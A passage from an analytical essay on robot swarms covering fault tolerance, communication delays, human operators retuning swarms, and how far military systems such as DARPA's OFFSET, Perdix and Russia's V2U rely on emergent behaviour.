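It is harder to rule out that AutoMoDe does well because its parts are well made. All its behaviours except "stop" include obstacle avoidance that people wrote for this robot, whereas an evolved network has to evolve its own. AutoMoDe's success may come from having few combinations to choose from, from the human knowledge in those combinations, or from both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test an equally small set of less well-made parts.

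A better search helped when the parts it could combine limited what it could find, but it gave no lasting benefit with neural networks. In *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015) gave AutoMoDe a more powerful search procedure and left its parts unchanged. In tests that included 350 runs with 20 robots, the new version outperformed both the old one and the human designers on the same five tasks.

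### A broken robot that still signals

Even a design that works well on real robots has to cope when some of them fail. In a simple calculation, adding robots always makes a swarm more reliable. If each robot has a 10 per cent chance of failing and one survivor can do the job, the chance that all of them fail is 1 per cent with two robots and 0.1 per cent with three. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield tested this assumption on a task that one robot cannot do alone.

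Ten e-pucks had to move as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect only whether the beacon's light reached it, not the light's direction. The robots at the front, which were lit, kept slightly further from their neighbours than the robots they shaded. This difference made the group drift towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. The drift required at least five robots.

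A robot that loses all power becomes an obstacle, and the others go round it. A robot that loses only its motors causes more trouble. It stays where it is but keeps sending the infrared signals that its neighbours use to stay together, so they are drawn back towards it. Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the last moving robots took to get away from the failed ones, over ten runs of each case:

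| Failure | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 seconds |

When two robots could not move but kept signalling, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs. Even in those six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

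Bjerknes and Winfield used these trials to estimate how reliability changes with the size of the swarm. They treated it as a system of N robots that works as long as at least k of them do. If robots fail independently after an average time T, the chance that one still works after time t is p = e^(−t/T), and

reliability = sum, for i from k to N, of C(N, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(N − i)

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N, so each term is the chance that exactly i robots still work. The researchers assumed from the trials that the swarm could tolerate the failure of 10 per cent of its robots. They set T to eight hours, a figure from a study of other mobile robots.

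The time t is how long the swarm needs to get clear of a failed robot. A larger swarm is wider, in proportion to √N, and also moves more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N. The time therefore grows in proportion to N, by about 88 seconds per robot. For three sizes of swarm, the formula gives:

| Robots | Time to get clear | Failures tolerated | Failures expected in that time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
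| 10 | 15 minutes | 1 | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 2 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4 | 4.6 | 0.51 |

Doubling the size of a swarm doubles the number of failures it can tolerate but almost quadruples the expected number, because twice as many robots are at risk for twice as long. More reliable robots make larger swarms practical. Raising the average time to failure from eight hours to 24 increases the number of robots that can work together with a reliability of 0.9 from about 20 to about 70.

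The numbers for larger swarms are rough because Bjerknes and Winfield ran trials with only ten robots and assumed in their calculation that every failure was the worst kind. Their conclusion is also limited to tasks that robots can do only as a team. If each robot can work alone, as in searching separate parts of a field, the swarm usually loses only a failed robot's share of the work. Still, one counterexample is enough to disprove the general claim that adding robots makes a swarm more reliable.

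That claim is still common. In *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) describe swarms as "highly tolerant to the failure of individual robots" and say this robustness comes for free. The description fits robots that fail completely, but Winfield's experiment with Bjerknes shows that it does not fit all partial failures. Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial swarm in real-world use, so there was little experience of how often each kind of failure happens outside the laboratory.

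### Late, wrong and missing information

Working robots can also disturb a swarm when the information they exchange is late or inaccurate. If a drone flies at 8 metres per second and its messages arrive one second late, it is 8 metres away from the position its neighbours receive. Errors in the reported position add to this. If two drones each measure their own position with an error of up to 2 metres, they can be 4 metres closer together than calculated.

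Delay also makes robots overcorrect. Suppose a drone is too far from its proper place and corrects the error at a rate of k times the error as it was τ seconds ago:

rate of change of error = −k × error τ seconds ago

The error shrinks smoothly if k × τ is at most about 0.37. Between 0.37 and 1.57, the drone repeatedly overshoots before it settles, and above 1.57 the swings keep growing. A k of 2 per second works well with a delay of 0.1 seconds (k × τ = 0.2), but with a delay of one second (k × τ = 2) the drone never settles. A strong response that works best in a simulation without delay can therefore be dangerous on a real drone.

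Vásárhelyi and colleagues still had to make adjustments by hand to damp oscillations in their drones, even though they had simulated a one-second delay during the search. All the sources of error act together in flight, so these adjustments do not show how much harm each source does.

Lost messages leave a robot with old information about its neighbours. If robots send ten messages a second and half are lost at random, a robot will have missed all of the last five messages from a given neighbour about 3 per cent of the time. If it has ten neighbours, its information on at least one of them will be half a second old or more about 27 per cent of the time. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* simulates such losses by giving each message a fixed chance of disappearing. Radio losses often come in bursts, for example when something blocks the signal, and a burst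 leaves longer gaps than random losses at the same average rate. Heavy losses can also split the swarm into groups that are out of contact with each other.

An opponent can cause similar problems on purpose by feeding a swarm misleading local information. Winfield and colleagues ask separately whether malicious actors can subvert the emergent behaviour and whether they can hack individual robots. Protecting each robot's software is not enough, because a robot that follows its rule correctly can still do the wrong thing if its information is false. In Bjerknes and Winfield's trials, a single faulty robot sometimes stranded a healthy one, so one disturbed robot can endanger others even without an attacker.

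### Which remedies have worked?

Engineers often add random noise to simulated sensors and motors so that a search cannot rely on perfect ones. Hasselmann and colleagues did this for all their methods and also varied the starting positions. On the real robots, the evolved networks still performed little better than random movement.

A second simulator with different settings can catch some designs that rely too heavily on the first. In Ligot and Birattari's comparison, such a simulator picked the better program in 54 per cent of the pairs, compared with 47 per cent for the first simulator, and following its choice lost 22 per cent of the better program's score instead of 26. It was much better at predicting how badly a neural network would do than at choosing between two programs. It is useful as a warning of a large drop in performance, but it cannot replace a test on robots.

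Simpler, ready-made parts have worked best in the Brussels experiments. They performed about equally well in finite-state machines and in behaviour trees, a kind of decision diagram from video games, which suggests that the parts matter more than how a program connects them. However, using ready-made parts limits the choice of behaviours. With a large search budget, the finite-state machines learned in simulation to avoid the nest while looking for food, a strategy the behaviour trees could not express.

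Designers can also make the simulated robots less capable than the real ones, so that if a rule works in simulation, the real robots should have some capacity to spare. *Simulate Less, Expect More* (2023) contrasts this with the two usual responses to a failed test, which are to make the simulation more detailed or to improve the robot. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) applied the idea to transfer newly discovered group behaviours to a fleet of robots that cost about 80 dollars each. Its procedure is to measure the real robots, put the measurements into a simple simulator, run experiments there, and repeat them on the robots, changing the robots or the simulator where necessary.

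None of these methods repairs a robot that breaks during a mission. The other robots have to notice the fault and respond to it. Bjerknes and Winfield describe earlier work by Christensen and colleagues in which robots flash in sync, like fireflies, so that working robots can find and remove a failed one. A robot that has lost only its motors may still signal normally, which makes its fault harder to detect. Millard (2016) developed a method for robots to detect faults in one another, because adding robots does not solve the problem of partial failure.

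Many faults develop gradually, so *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes that a swarm deal with a deteriorating robot before it fails and hinders the others. In almost all the cases tested, this worked as well as or better than reacting to faults after they appeared. It cannot help with faults that give no warning. Jin and colleagues also included robot failures in their 2026 tests of PhySwarm, but only in simulation.

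Tuning on the robots themselves avoids the reality gap but takes far longer. In the 2014 experiment, each automatic method used 200,000 simulated runs per task and finished in about 2 hours and 20 minutes on a cluster with 400 processor cores. That many two-minute runs on one real swarm would take 278 days, even without pauses for charging or repairs. Hasselmann and colleagues describe a compromise by Koos and colleagues that needs only occasional runs on real robots. It uses those runs to learn where the simulator is wrong and limits the search to programs whose real performance the simulator should predict well. As of 2021, Hasselmann and colleagues knew of no use of it in swarm robotics.

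Robots that tune themselves while they work usually cannot tell how well the group is doing, because each one senses only its own surroundings. In the Brussels experiments, an overhead camera tracked every robot and a computer calculated the score. A swarm in the field would need another way to measure its performance before it could improve its own settings.

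## Can a commander retune a swarm during a mission?

A person who can see the whole swarm may be able to judge how well it is doing, even though no single robot can. Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, give two other reasons for keeping an operator involved: the operator may have information the robots lack, and the mission's aims may change.

A swarm can also take less work to direct than the same number of separate robots. An operator who must attend to each robot in turn has ten times as much work with 100 robots as with ten, but one command can direct a whole swarm if the robots coordinate among themselves. This advantage shrinks when the operator has to divide the swarm, because each group then needs its own commands and the groups may interfere with one another.

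### Four kinds of influence

Kolling and colleagues distinguish four ways to influence a running swarm: switching algorithms, changing parameters, altering the environment and steering selected robots. An operator can combine them.

The simplest way to retune a swarm during a mission is to switch its behaviour. The operator picks a behaviour from a library, such as flocking or spreading out, and the robots carry it out without further help. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a field experiment in the US OFFSET programme in which a swarm commander chose new courses of action as the situation changed, and a swarm operator sent them to the robots. The operator can choose only from behaviours prepared beforehand.

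Operators can adjust a swarm more finely by changing a parameter, but there is much less evidence that they can do this well. In 2015 Kolling and colleagues found no user studies of it, and noted that designers usually set parameters before a mission. One simulated system let an operator change the "personality" of drones, including how readily they accepted suggestions about where to go, but its developers published no results.

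Later systems come closer to live retuning. In *Human-guided Swarms* (2024), a supervisor in virtual reality guides small drones by moving, and one parameter sets how much the drones follow these movements rather than their own rules. An operator could change this parameter during a run, although the researchers kept it constant. *Fluidic Body* (2026) treats the robots as a fluid whose properties a person changes with hand movements. It argues that specifying a destination or a shape is not enough to direct a swarm, because flowing round an obstacle and pushing an object require different behaviour.

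An operator can influence a swarm without changing the robots' rules or parameters by placing a virtual beacon or digital pheromone in the environment. Robots that detect it respond as their existing rules specify. The effect is local and lasts until the beacon or pheromone disappears. Researchers have used virtual pheromones to control up to 50,000 robots in simulation. But untrained operators did better at a foraging task with direct selection than with beacons when both methods offered the same seven behaviours.

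The fourth method is to steer a few leaders. Other robots can copy a leader's heading if they recognise it as a leader; otherwise, the leader only shifts the average heading of its neighbours. Kolling and colleagues report that recognisable leaders gave operators better control, but unrecognised ones worked better when the robots' sensors were very inaccurate. Leaders do not have to be permanent, and *Human Control of Robot Swarms with Dynamic Leaders* investigates choosing them during a run.

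Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues (2011), in *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, found evidence that groups hold together better when each robot reacts to its nearest neighbours than when it reacts to every robot within a fixed distance. But such groups can produce fewer kinds of behaviour.

A commander can sometimes change what a swarm does by steering a few agents, without changing any parameters. In one simulation, researchers chose settings that allowed both a flock and a rotating ring, then switched the group between them this way. Brown, Kerman and Goodrich, in *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors*, propose that operators should generally manage the group's stable states instead of individual robots. Designers still have to find settings beforehand that allow the states the operator wants.

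### What Kira and Potter tested

In 2009 Zsolt Kira and Mitchell Potter tried two ways of letting a human control a swarm that uses artificial physics, the method Spears and colleagues developed for spacing. In the top-down version, the operator sets properties of the whole group, such as its radius or the greatest distance between robots. Software then adjusts the forces between the robots, so the operator doesn't have to solve the inverse problem during a mission.

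The bottom-up version adds virtual agents to the swarm. These exist only as points in the software, but the robots respond to them through simulated gravity. An evolutionary search finds where to place the points and which parameters to give them to produce a particular result, such as splitting the group in two.

Kira and Potter tested the algorithms on the task of defending a resource, first in simulation with six agents and three virtual ones, and then in a laboratory with six Pioneer robots. Kolling and colleagues call the work preliminary and report no experiments with human operators. The tests left open whether a person under time pressure would choose good settings, and six robots are too few to show much about how a large swarm would respond.

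### A late or partial view

An operator far from the swarm sees it as it was some time ago, and each command takes time to arrive. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues measured the effect of this delay in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012). They asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated robots round a 100-by-100-metre area with 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at the same time, so keeping the group together helped.

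In some runs, messages took 10 seconds in each direction, so operators saw the effect of a command 20 seconds after sending it. The robots moved at 0.5 metres per second and could travel 10 metres in that time.

Operators found 19.9 targets on average without the delay and 16.7 with it. Adding a predictive display raised the delayed score to 18.9. The display showed where each robot would be if it kept its present speed and heading, up to the point where the operator's latest command would take effect. This score was not significantly different from the score without delay, though a study of 21 people could miss a modest difference. A straight-line projection suits robots that hold their course, but it would be a poor guide to a swarm near a threshold, which may change its behaviour without any command.

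An operator does not always need to know where every robot is. In another foraging experiment that Kolling and colleagues review, operators who saw only the swarm's centre and average orientation did about as well as those who saw every robot's position. But such a summary can hide a serious problem. If a swarm splits into equal halves 60 metres apart, the reported centre is 30 metres from both, where there may be no robots. A measure of how widely the robots are spread would help to reveal the split.

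Operators also have to predict what a command will do. Kolling and colleagues describe a study in which people tried to cover as much of an area with obstacles as possible by choosing between an algorithm that spread the robots out and one that gathered them. Over 50 trials, the share of correct choices rose from 60 to 80 per cent. People can apparently learn how a swarm responds, but the participants chose between only two options, and a parameter can have many values.

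Losing robots during a mission may add to the operator's workload. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) reports that workload stayed high while a swarm slowly shrank, even though performance hardly changed. The participants only monitored the robots, so the study did not measure the extra work of retuning them.

### When only some robots get the message

Radio losses can leave different robots with different settings. Suppose each broadcast of a new setting reaches a random 80 of 100 robots. After three broadcasts, there is still a 55 per cent chance that at least one robot has missed them all. After five, the chance is about 3 per cent. But a robot behind a building may miss every broadcast.

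Until a new setting reaches every robot, the swarm runs on two settings at once. Suppose the robots use Spears and colleagues' spacing rule and the operator reduces the desired distance from 50 units to 30. Two robots with the old setting settle 50 units apart, and two with the new one settle 30 apart. But if a mixed pair starts at rest 40 units apart, the robot with the new setting is too far from its neighbour and moves towards it, while the other is too close and moves away. If the rest of the rule is the same, the forces are equally strong, so the gap stays at 40 units and the robot with the new setting chases the other indefinitely.

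Hiroki Sayama, a complexity researcher, explored such mixtures in a simulation he called "swarm chemistry". His agents follow rules like those of boids, but each type has its own values for parameters such as speed, sensing range and strength of cohesion. When he mixed types, they often separated and formed structures that no type formed alone, such as a core of one type inside a shell of another. Sayama was looking for interesting patterns, so his work doesn't show how often a missed update would cause trouble in a robot swarm.

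The effect of a partial update can be hard to notice. Suppose 100 robots are flying east and the operator tells them once to turn north, but only 80 receive the command. If every robot then takes the average heading of the whole group, the 20 that missed the command act as unintended leaders, and the swarm ends up flying about 14 degrees east of north. The order parameter is 1 because the robots' headings agree perfectly, even though the direction is wrong.

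Robots can pass updates to each other. Kolling and colleagues describe a swarm of 112 robots in which a "gateway" robot received new software and broadcast it to the others. If each setting has a version number, a robot can also replace its setting whenever it meets a neighbour with a newer version. Relaying updates doesn't reach robots that have lost contact, and it spreads a mistaken setting as efficiently as a correct one. Because of hysteresis, resending the old value may not undo the mistake.

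### Why it can help to wait

Even a correct command that reaches every robot can come too early. Researchers use the term "neglect benevolence" for cases where a swarm does better if the operator waits a while before giving the next command.

A simple calculation shows how waiting can save time. Suppose robots are forming a ring that is growing from a radius of 2 metres towards 12, and the commander decides that it should be 10. The radius changes at this rate:

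rate of change = 0.1 per second × (target radius − present radius)

The ring grows more slowly as it approaches its target size. If the operator immediately changes the target from 12 metres to 10, the ring takes about 44 seconds to get within 10 centimetres of the new target. If the operator leaves the target at 12 metres for now, the ring grows faster and reaches 9.9 metres after about 16 seconds. Changing the target to 10 metres at that moment keeps the ring within 10 centimetres of the right size.

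Waiting too long is worse than acting at once. After a 40-second wait, the ring has a radius of 11.8 metres and has to shrink again, so the whole process takes about 69 seconds.

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) defines the effect formally, proves that it exists in a class of linear systems and presents an algorithm that calculates the best time to give a command. A student poster with the same title (Thome, 2014) describes a demonstration with several small wheeled robots called TurtleBots.

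In a flock, waiting before sending a new command can also help because it gives the robots time to agree on a heading. In Walker and colleagues' simulation, each robot misread a heading command by a random amount. The robots then corrected these errors by averaging their headings with those of their neighbours every two seconds. Each new command brought the errors back, and if it came too soon, the robots had not yet agreed on the previous heading.

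Operators gave an average of 27.8 commands without the communication delay and 17.8 with it, because the delay made them wait to see what happened. The swarm was also better connected with the delay, averaging 0.111 rather than 0.084 on a measure that is zero when the swarm has split and rises as its links get stronger.

This study showed that frequent commands made the swarm less cohesive, but it did not show that they made it less successful. Kolling and colleagues later cited it as evidence that operators who gave frequent commands performed worse, yet operators without the delay gave the most commands and also found the most targets. Walker and colleagues also compared operators by how often they used a second command, which made robots keep a suitable distance from one another. Those who used it often had better-connected swarms but larger heading errors, and the groups did not differ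 in the number of targets they found.

Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* that participants learned to approximate the best moment to change a swarm's formation, and that they could do better with displays that showed how close the robots were to agreement. But a commander may not have time to wait for that moment. An order to stop near people has to go out at once, even if it disrupts the formation.

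### Robots that tune themselves

Robots that adjust their own parameters, as Jond's simulated agents did, do not depend on an operator to time the change or a radio link to transmit it. But John Harvey, who co-wrote the study of chaos in boids, notes that self-adjustment adds unpredictability.

The left-or-right model shows one way this can happen. Suppose 65 per cent of the robots should take one route and 35 per cent the other, so m should be 0.30. Each robot raises K when the split is too even and lowers it when the split is too uneven. The group reaches the right split when K is about 1.03, just past the threshold at 1. The robots have tuned themselves to a point where small changes have large effects, although no designer chose that point.

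At that setting, a small disturbance takes about 11 rounds to halve. Like an impatient operator, robots that adjust K every round keep reacting to an imbalance that their earlier adjustments are already correcting, so they may overshoot.

Self-tuning also makes the swarm harder to supervise. If robots in different places choose different values, the swarm becomes a mixture again, and the operator has no single setting to check. Designers can limit how far each parameter can change, as Jond did, but the permitted range can still include a threshold at which the swarm's behaviour changes.

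### How much should a commander control?

Military writers have debated for decades how much control a commander should try to keep over a network of forces. Much of the debate was originally about soldiers and their units. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) traces how these ideas influenced plans for robot swarms.

David Alberts and Richard Hayes, who wrote for the US Defense Department's Command and Control Research Program, argued that nobody can impose control on a complex adaptive system, a network whose members keep adjusting to one another and their surroundings. They used "control" to mean keeping behaviour within acceptable bounds or bringing it back when it strays, and they thought this could only be done indirectly.

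That describes the retuning of a flock well, but it is too strong as a general claim about robots. Walker and colleagues gave their operators direct control through a stop command that switched off every robot's motors, although with a 10-second delay the robots would travel another 5 metres before it took effect. An operator who can shape an emergent pattern only indirectly may still be able to end it directly, provided the message arrives.

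Major John Schmitt, who led the revision of the US Marine Corps's command doctrine in the 1990s, went further than Alberts and Hayes. He said that command should keep an organisation "surfing on the edge" of being out of control, because it is most adaptive there. This is doubtful advice for a robot swarm. A swarm that behaved like the left-or-right model would settle most slowly near its threshold, so its operator would have to wait longest there before giving the next command.

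According to Hälterlein, a commander who governs a swarm too little lets harmful behaviour develop, but one who governs it too much can suppress useful self-organisation or even cause the behaviour they meant to prevent. The experiments on neglect benevolence lend some support to the concern about governing too much.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, favours mission-level control, in which a human sets a swarm's goals and limits and lets the swarm carry out the mission. This resembles "mission command", in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. But subordinates can use their judgement when an order is incomplete, or ask what it means. A swarm does whatever its rules and parameters produce, so mission-level control depends heavily on how well designers tuned them beforehand.

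There is also some evidence against delegating everything to the swarm. Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators could let a swarm spread out by itself or direct selected groups to particular points. Operators did best when they used both methods. This result does not settle whether either arrangement meets legal standards of human control.

John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, whose work at the RAND Corporation helped to popularise military swarming, wanted networks to take over much of the role of hierarchies, but they insisted that someone must keep "topsight", an overall view of the situation, which they thought models based on animal swarms lacked. They doubted that military swarms should be fully autonomous or do without central strategic control.

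A commander could in principle follow both Scharre's advice and that of Arquilla and Ronfeldt by delegating execution while keeping an overall view. But an overall view requires information from the swarm, and armed forces want swarms partly because they can keep operating when communications fail. A brief summary may be enough to steer the swarm, but confirming that every robot has adopted a new setting requires a report from each one. If contact is lost, the robots continue with the last settings they received, and the commander cannot see the result or change it. A mission-level order therefore has to specify how long its settings remain valid and what the robots should do afterwards.

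## Do today's military swarms rely on emergent behaviour?

Armed forces and manufacturers use the word "swarm" for many kinds of system, and public accounts suggest that few of them depend on patterns that emerge from local rules. More often, a person, a plan or a central computer decides what the group will do, and the vehicles work out the details. Vehicles can coordinate in at least five ways:

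- They follow routes and timetables that someone prepared beforehand, as in a drone light show.
- They follow a rule that stops two of them from choosing the same task, such as a list of priorities.
- They negotiate over tasks, for example by comparing how far each of them is from a job.
- They carry out a "play", such as searching a building, that an operator has picked from a library.
- They organise themselves by reacting to their neighbours, as boids do.

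Self-organisation relies on emergence, but plans, lists and plays do not, because someone has already decided how the group will divide or arrange itself. Negotiation is a borderline case because nobody decides in advance which vehicle gets which job, but every vehicle is programmed with the goal of one vehicle per job. A single system can combine several of these methods.

### Dividing tasks by priority

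Priority lists predate the current interest in swarms. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 reprint from The Economist, Britain's Brimstone missile has used a simple version for more than 20 years so that missiles fired together go to different targets in order of priority. A fixed list is enough if nothing goes wrong, but vehicles must observe or communicate with one another to reassign a task after a loss.

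Nemyx, software from the American company Auterion, adds that communication. In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video of a test from its Swarm Forge programme in which one operator supervised three small drones with live munitions as they struck separate targets. The Polish technology site Chip.pl reports that Nemyx runs on each drone and that the drones divide their tasks according to set priorities. Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, says that if one drone is lost, another takes over its task.

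Three drones can divide three tasks, one each, in only six ways, and a priority list determines which one they use. If every drone has the same list and the same information, the group will reach the same result as a central computer. The test is therefore evidence that one person can supervise three armed drones on a range, but the drones did not need self-organisation to do it. Meier called the decision to use live warheads a sign of "historic" trust, but the customer's trust does not show how reliable the drones are.

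Ukrainian companies have used small groups of drones in combat. Swarmer reportedly had its first success in September 2025, in which a single operator found the target with a scout drone and two bombers carried out the attack themselves. The company says it has since tested up to 25 drones. Pasika, a system from Sine Engineering, lets drones fly themselves to a chosen area and circle there, in radio contact, until an operator assigns targets. One Ukrainian National Guard operator called it highly effective.

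Small groups can self-organise, as Jond's five simulated agents did when they formed a vortex. But three drones that carry different equipment, with an operator picking the target, do not need to self-organise. Some Ukrainian analysts cited in The Straits Times expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, mainly because the networks through which drones share data are hard to enlarge.

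A large number of drones is not evidence of a swarm, because drones with one pilot each could look much the same from the ground. Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on 13 March 2026, and The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role.

### OFFSET's playbook

The best-documented military programme is OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 2017. It aimed to let small infantry units use up to 250 air and ground robots in cities. Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each led a team. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports that the two teams together fielded more than 300 vehicles at Fort Campbell, Tennessee.

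The experiment took place in November 2021 in a mock town about 300 metres across, with some 45 buildings. The robots looked for printed square codes that represented people, explosives and clues. Software can read these codes far more easily than it can recognise the real things, so the experiment tested coordination more than perception.

Both teams built their plays in three layers. The operator orders a tactic, such as scanning an area. Software breaks the tactic into primitives, which are behaviours for individual robots, and each primitive uses algorithms for jobs such as planning a path. Northrop's engineers describe one opening plan in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*. Three fixed-wing aircraft began scanning the town immediately, quadcopters set out for three smaller areas a minute later, and ground robots left for two northern zones a minute after that. The operator drew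 the areas and the ground route by hand, and added no-go zones around trees that were missing from the map. The operator needed nine tactics to send out all the available robots.

The robots spread across the town because a person had drawn areas for them. Northrop's engineers consider "multi-robot system" a more accurate name than "swarm". Their robots could relay messages to one another over a decentralised radio network, without a central mast, but a central program assigned the tasks. If that program failed, the operator could no longer command the group.

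Raytheon's team relied on a central dispatcher and a radio base station. If the commander did not choose particular vehicles for a tactic, the dispatcher picked nearby ones with the right equipment. In some tactics, the vehicles decided more for themselves, receiving one another's positions and avoiding each other. The team's library also included flocking and following, but the typical missions it describes consist mostly of prepared search and surveillance tasks.

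Northrop's engineers planned to have the robots assign tasks among themselves and to improve the way they bid for them. Bidding would remove the dependence on one program, though it can produce poor results for the group. Suppose robot A stands on a straight street between two buildings, 20 metres from building 1 and 30 metres from building 2. Robot B is 30 metres from building 1 and 80 metres from building 2. If the robots bid for building 1 first, A wins because it is closer, and B has to travel 80 metres to building 2. Together they travel 100 metres, but they would travel only 60 if they swapped buildings.

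### What one operator managed

One Northrop operator directed 174 vehicles at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, and the team ran operations for up to three and a half hours. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports a company statement that the swarm found about 600 of the experiment's coded objects in roughly 20 minutes. The engineers' own account shows that this run used 100 vehicles. Errors in position and sensing kept the ground robots from entering buildings, so the team mostly took part in the scouting phase and could not complete the later phases.

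Raytheon's operator controlled 130 physical drones and 30 simulated ones, according to C4ISRNET. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that the team had hoped to bring at least 250 physical vehicles but ended up with 183. In Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm*, Shane Clark of Raytheon BBN said that the operator dealt with the robots "as a collective, not as individuals". That describes the operator's controls, and an operator can experience the group as a collective even when a central dispatcher turns one command into a hundred separate instructions.

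The single operators also had help. At Northrop, a commander decided what to do, an engineer watched the vehicles' condition, a field officer managed operations on the ground, and eight or nine others handled logistics and safety. Raytheon's team needed people to change batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes in flight.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the workload of Raytheon's two commanders. Software estimated their workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using sensor readings such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and only 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates reached that level. At one estimate every five seconds, this is about half an hour of overload in nearly 17 hours.

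The real figure may be higher. The commanders' virtual-reality headsets left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a constant for visual workload, the average from a model of a different task. They argue that this is reasonable because a person is unlikely to be overloaded in every way at once. But the commanders followed the whole mission through the headset, and a constant doesn't show when they had too much to look at. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, and the researchers replaced its bad readings with random values around the average.

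Both commanders had helped to develop the system, so the result may not apply to ordinary soldiers. On the main measurement days, they had 81 to 93 physical vehicles, and simulated ones brought the total above 100. In the largest session, with 140 physical vehicles and 60 simulated ones, the two commanders shared the work. The study supports the claim that one expert can supervise about 100 vehicles with a prepared plan and a central dispatcher. It did not test whether self-organisation would make the job easier or harder.

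A group that does not rely on emergent behaviour can still produce it. When a large fleet launches from a small area, vehicles can get in one another's way even if each has a sensible route. The congestion study used simulations to look for better ways of launching such a fleet. Northrop's engineers describe a similar chain of effects among their robots. When some could not do their tasks reliably, others had to step in or the commander had to reconsider the plan.

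### Perdix and the claim of a shared brain

The evidence for self-organisation is stronger for Perdix. In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 of these small drones over China Lake, California. The US Department of Defense said the drones had shown collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing". William Roper, who headed the office in charge, said the swarm had no leader and could adapt as drones joined or left, but that humans would always be in the loop. Hälterlein adds that commanders address the swarm as a whole, and that it was supposed to rearrange itself when drones dropped out, which a few appeared to do.

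Roper gave two descriptions of how Perdix works that are hard to reconcile. He compared the drones to swarms in nature, where each animal reacts to its neighbours. But he also said that the drones share "one distributed brain" and that each of the 103 communicates with every other. If each drone has information about all the others, it can calculate a plan for the whole group and carry out its own part, without a leader but also without relying on local rules.

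The drones might also pass information from neighbour to neighbour until all of them have it. Each drone could then communicate only with its neighbours but still base its decisions on information from the whole swarm. The Department's announcement does not describe the rules or compare the formation before and after a loss. The clearest result it reports is that the hardware survived release at Mach 0.6 and minus 10 degrees Celsius. Hälterlein treats Perdix as a model of military self-organisation, but warns generally against accepting the claims of armed forces and developers at face value.

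### How one lost view can mislead a group

Each Russian V2U, an attack drone that first appeared in combat in February 2025, reportedly follows a rule to watch the drone ahead of it in a queue and take over that drone's task if it fails. The makers paint the drones' wings in different colours, and according to The Straits Times each colour marks a place in the queue. A drone that loses sight of its predecessor may act too early and cause those behind it to do the same.

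This is a local rule, because each drone needs only what it can see. But the rule links the drones in a chain, so a failure at one link misleads every drone behind it. A group of seven has six links. If each had a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 26 per cent. A single failure would mislead between one and six drones, depending on its place in the chain, or three and a half on average if every link were equally likely to fail.

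A flock that averages headings is less sensitive to a single error than a queue is. If nine of ten headings agree and the tenth is 90 degrees off, the average shifts by about 6 degrees. A drone in a queue has only one source of information, so it passes on the whole error.

The designers wrote the queue into the rules, so it is not emergent. The early movement of the whole tail is emergent, because no drone has an instruction to bring the others forward. Here emergence is a fault in a system meant to follow a fixed order. With armed drones, such a fault can have much worse consequences than a badly shaped formation.

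The evidence for this account is thin. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) traces reports of swarming to one Ukrainian expert, Serhii Beskrestnov, and notes that Ukraine's military intelligence directorate did not address whether the drones swarm. In May 2025 Beskrestnov described seven V2Us that formed a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk before diving at vehicles and people near a market. He said their different colours helped them recognise one another. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports coloured markings on only one of the seven, which would not fit a queue ordered by colour.

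Sources also disagree about whether the V2U has a radio. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian analysis of V2Us that lacked the parts needed for operator control, and concludes that the drone is probably fully autonomous. But Long War Journal reports that Ukrainian intelligence found a router and a SIM card, and that an operator can fly the drone manually. There may be several versions, and any with radios could coordinate by exchanging messages instead of watching one another.

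Seven drones could circle a village because they react to one another or because each has an instruction to circle the same point, so the circle alone does not show whether their behaviour is emergent. The same is true of the six circling agents in Vega and Nowzari's example.

### Trials without a published method

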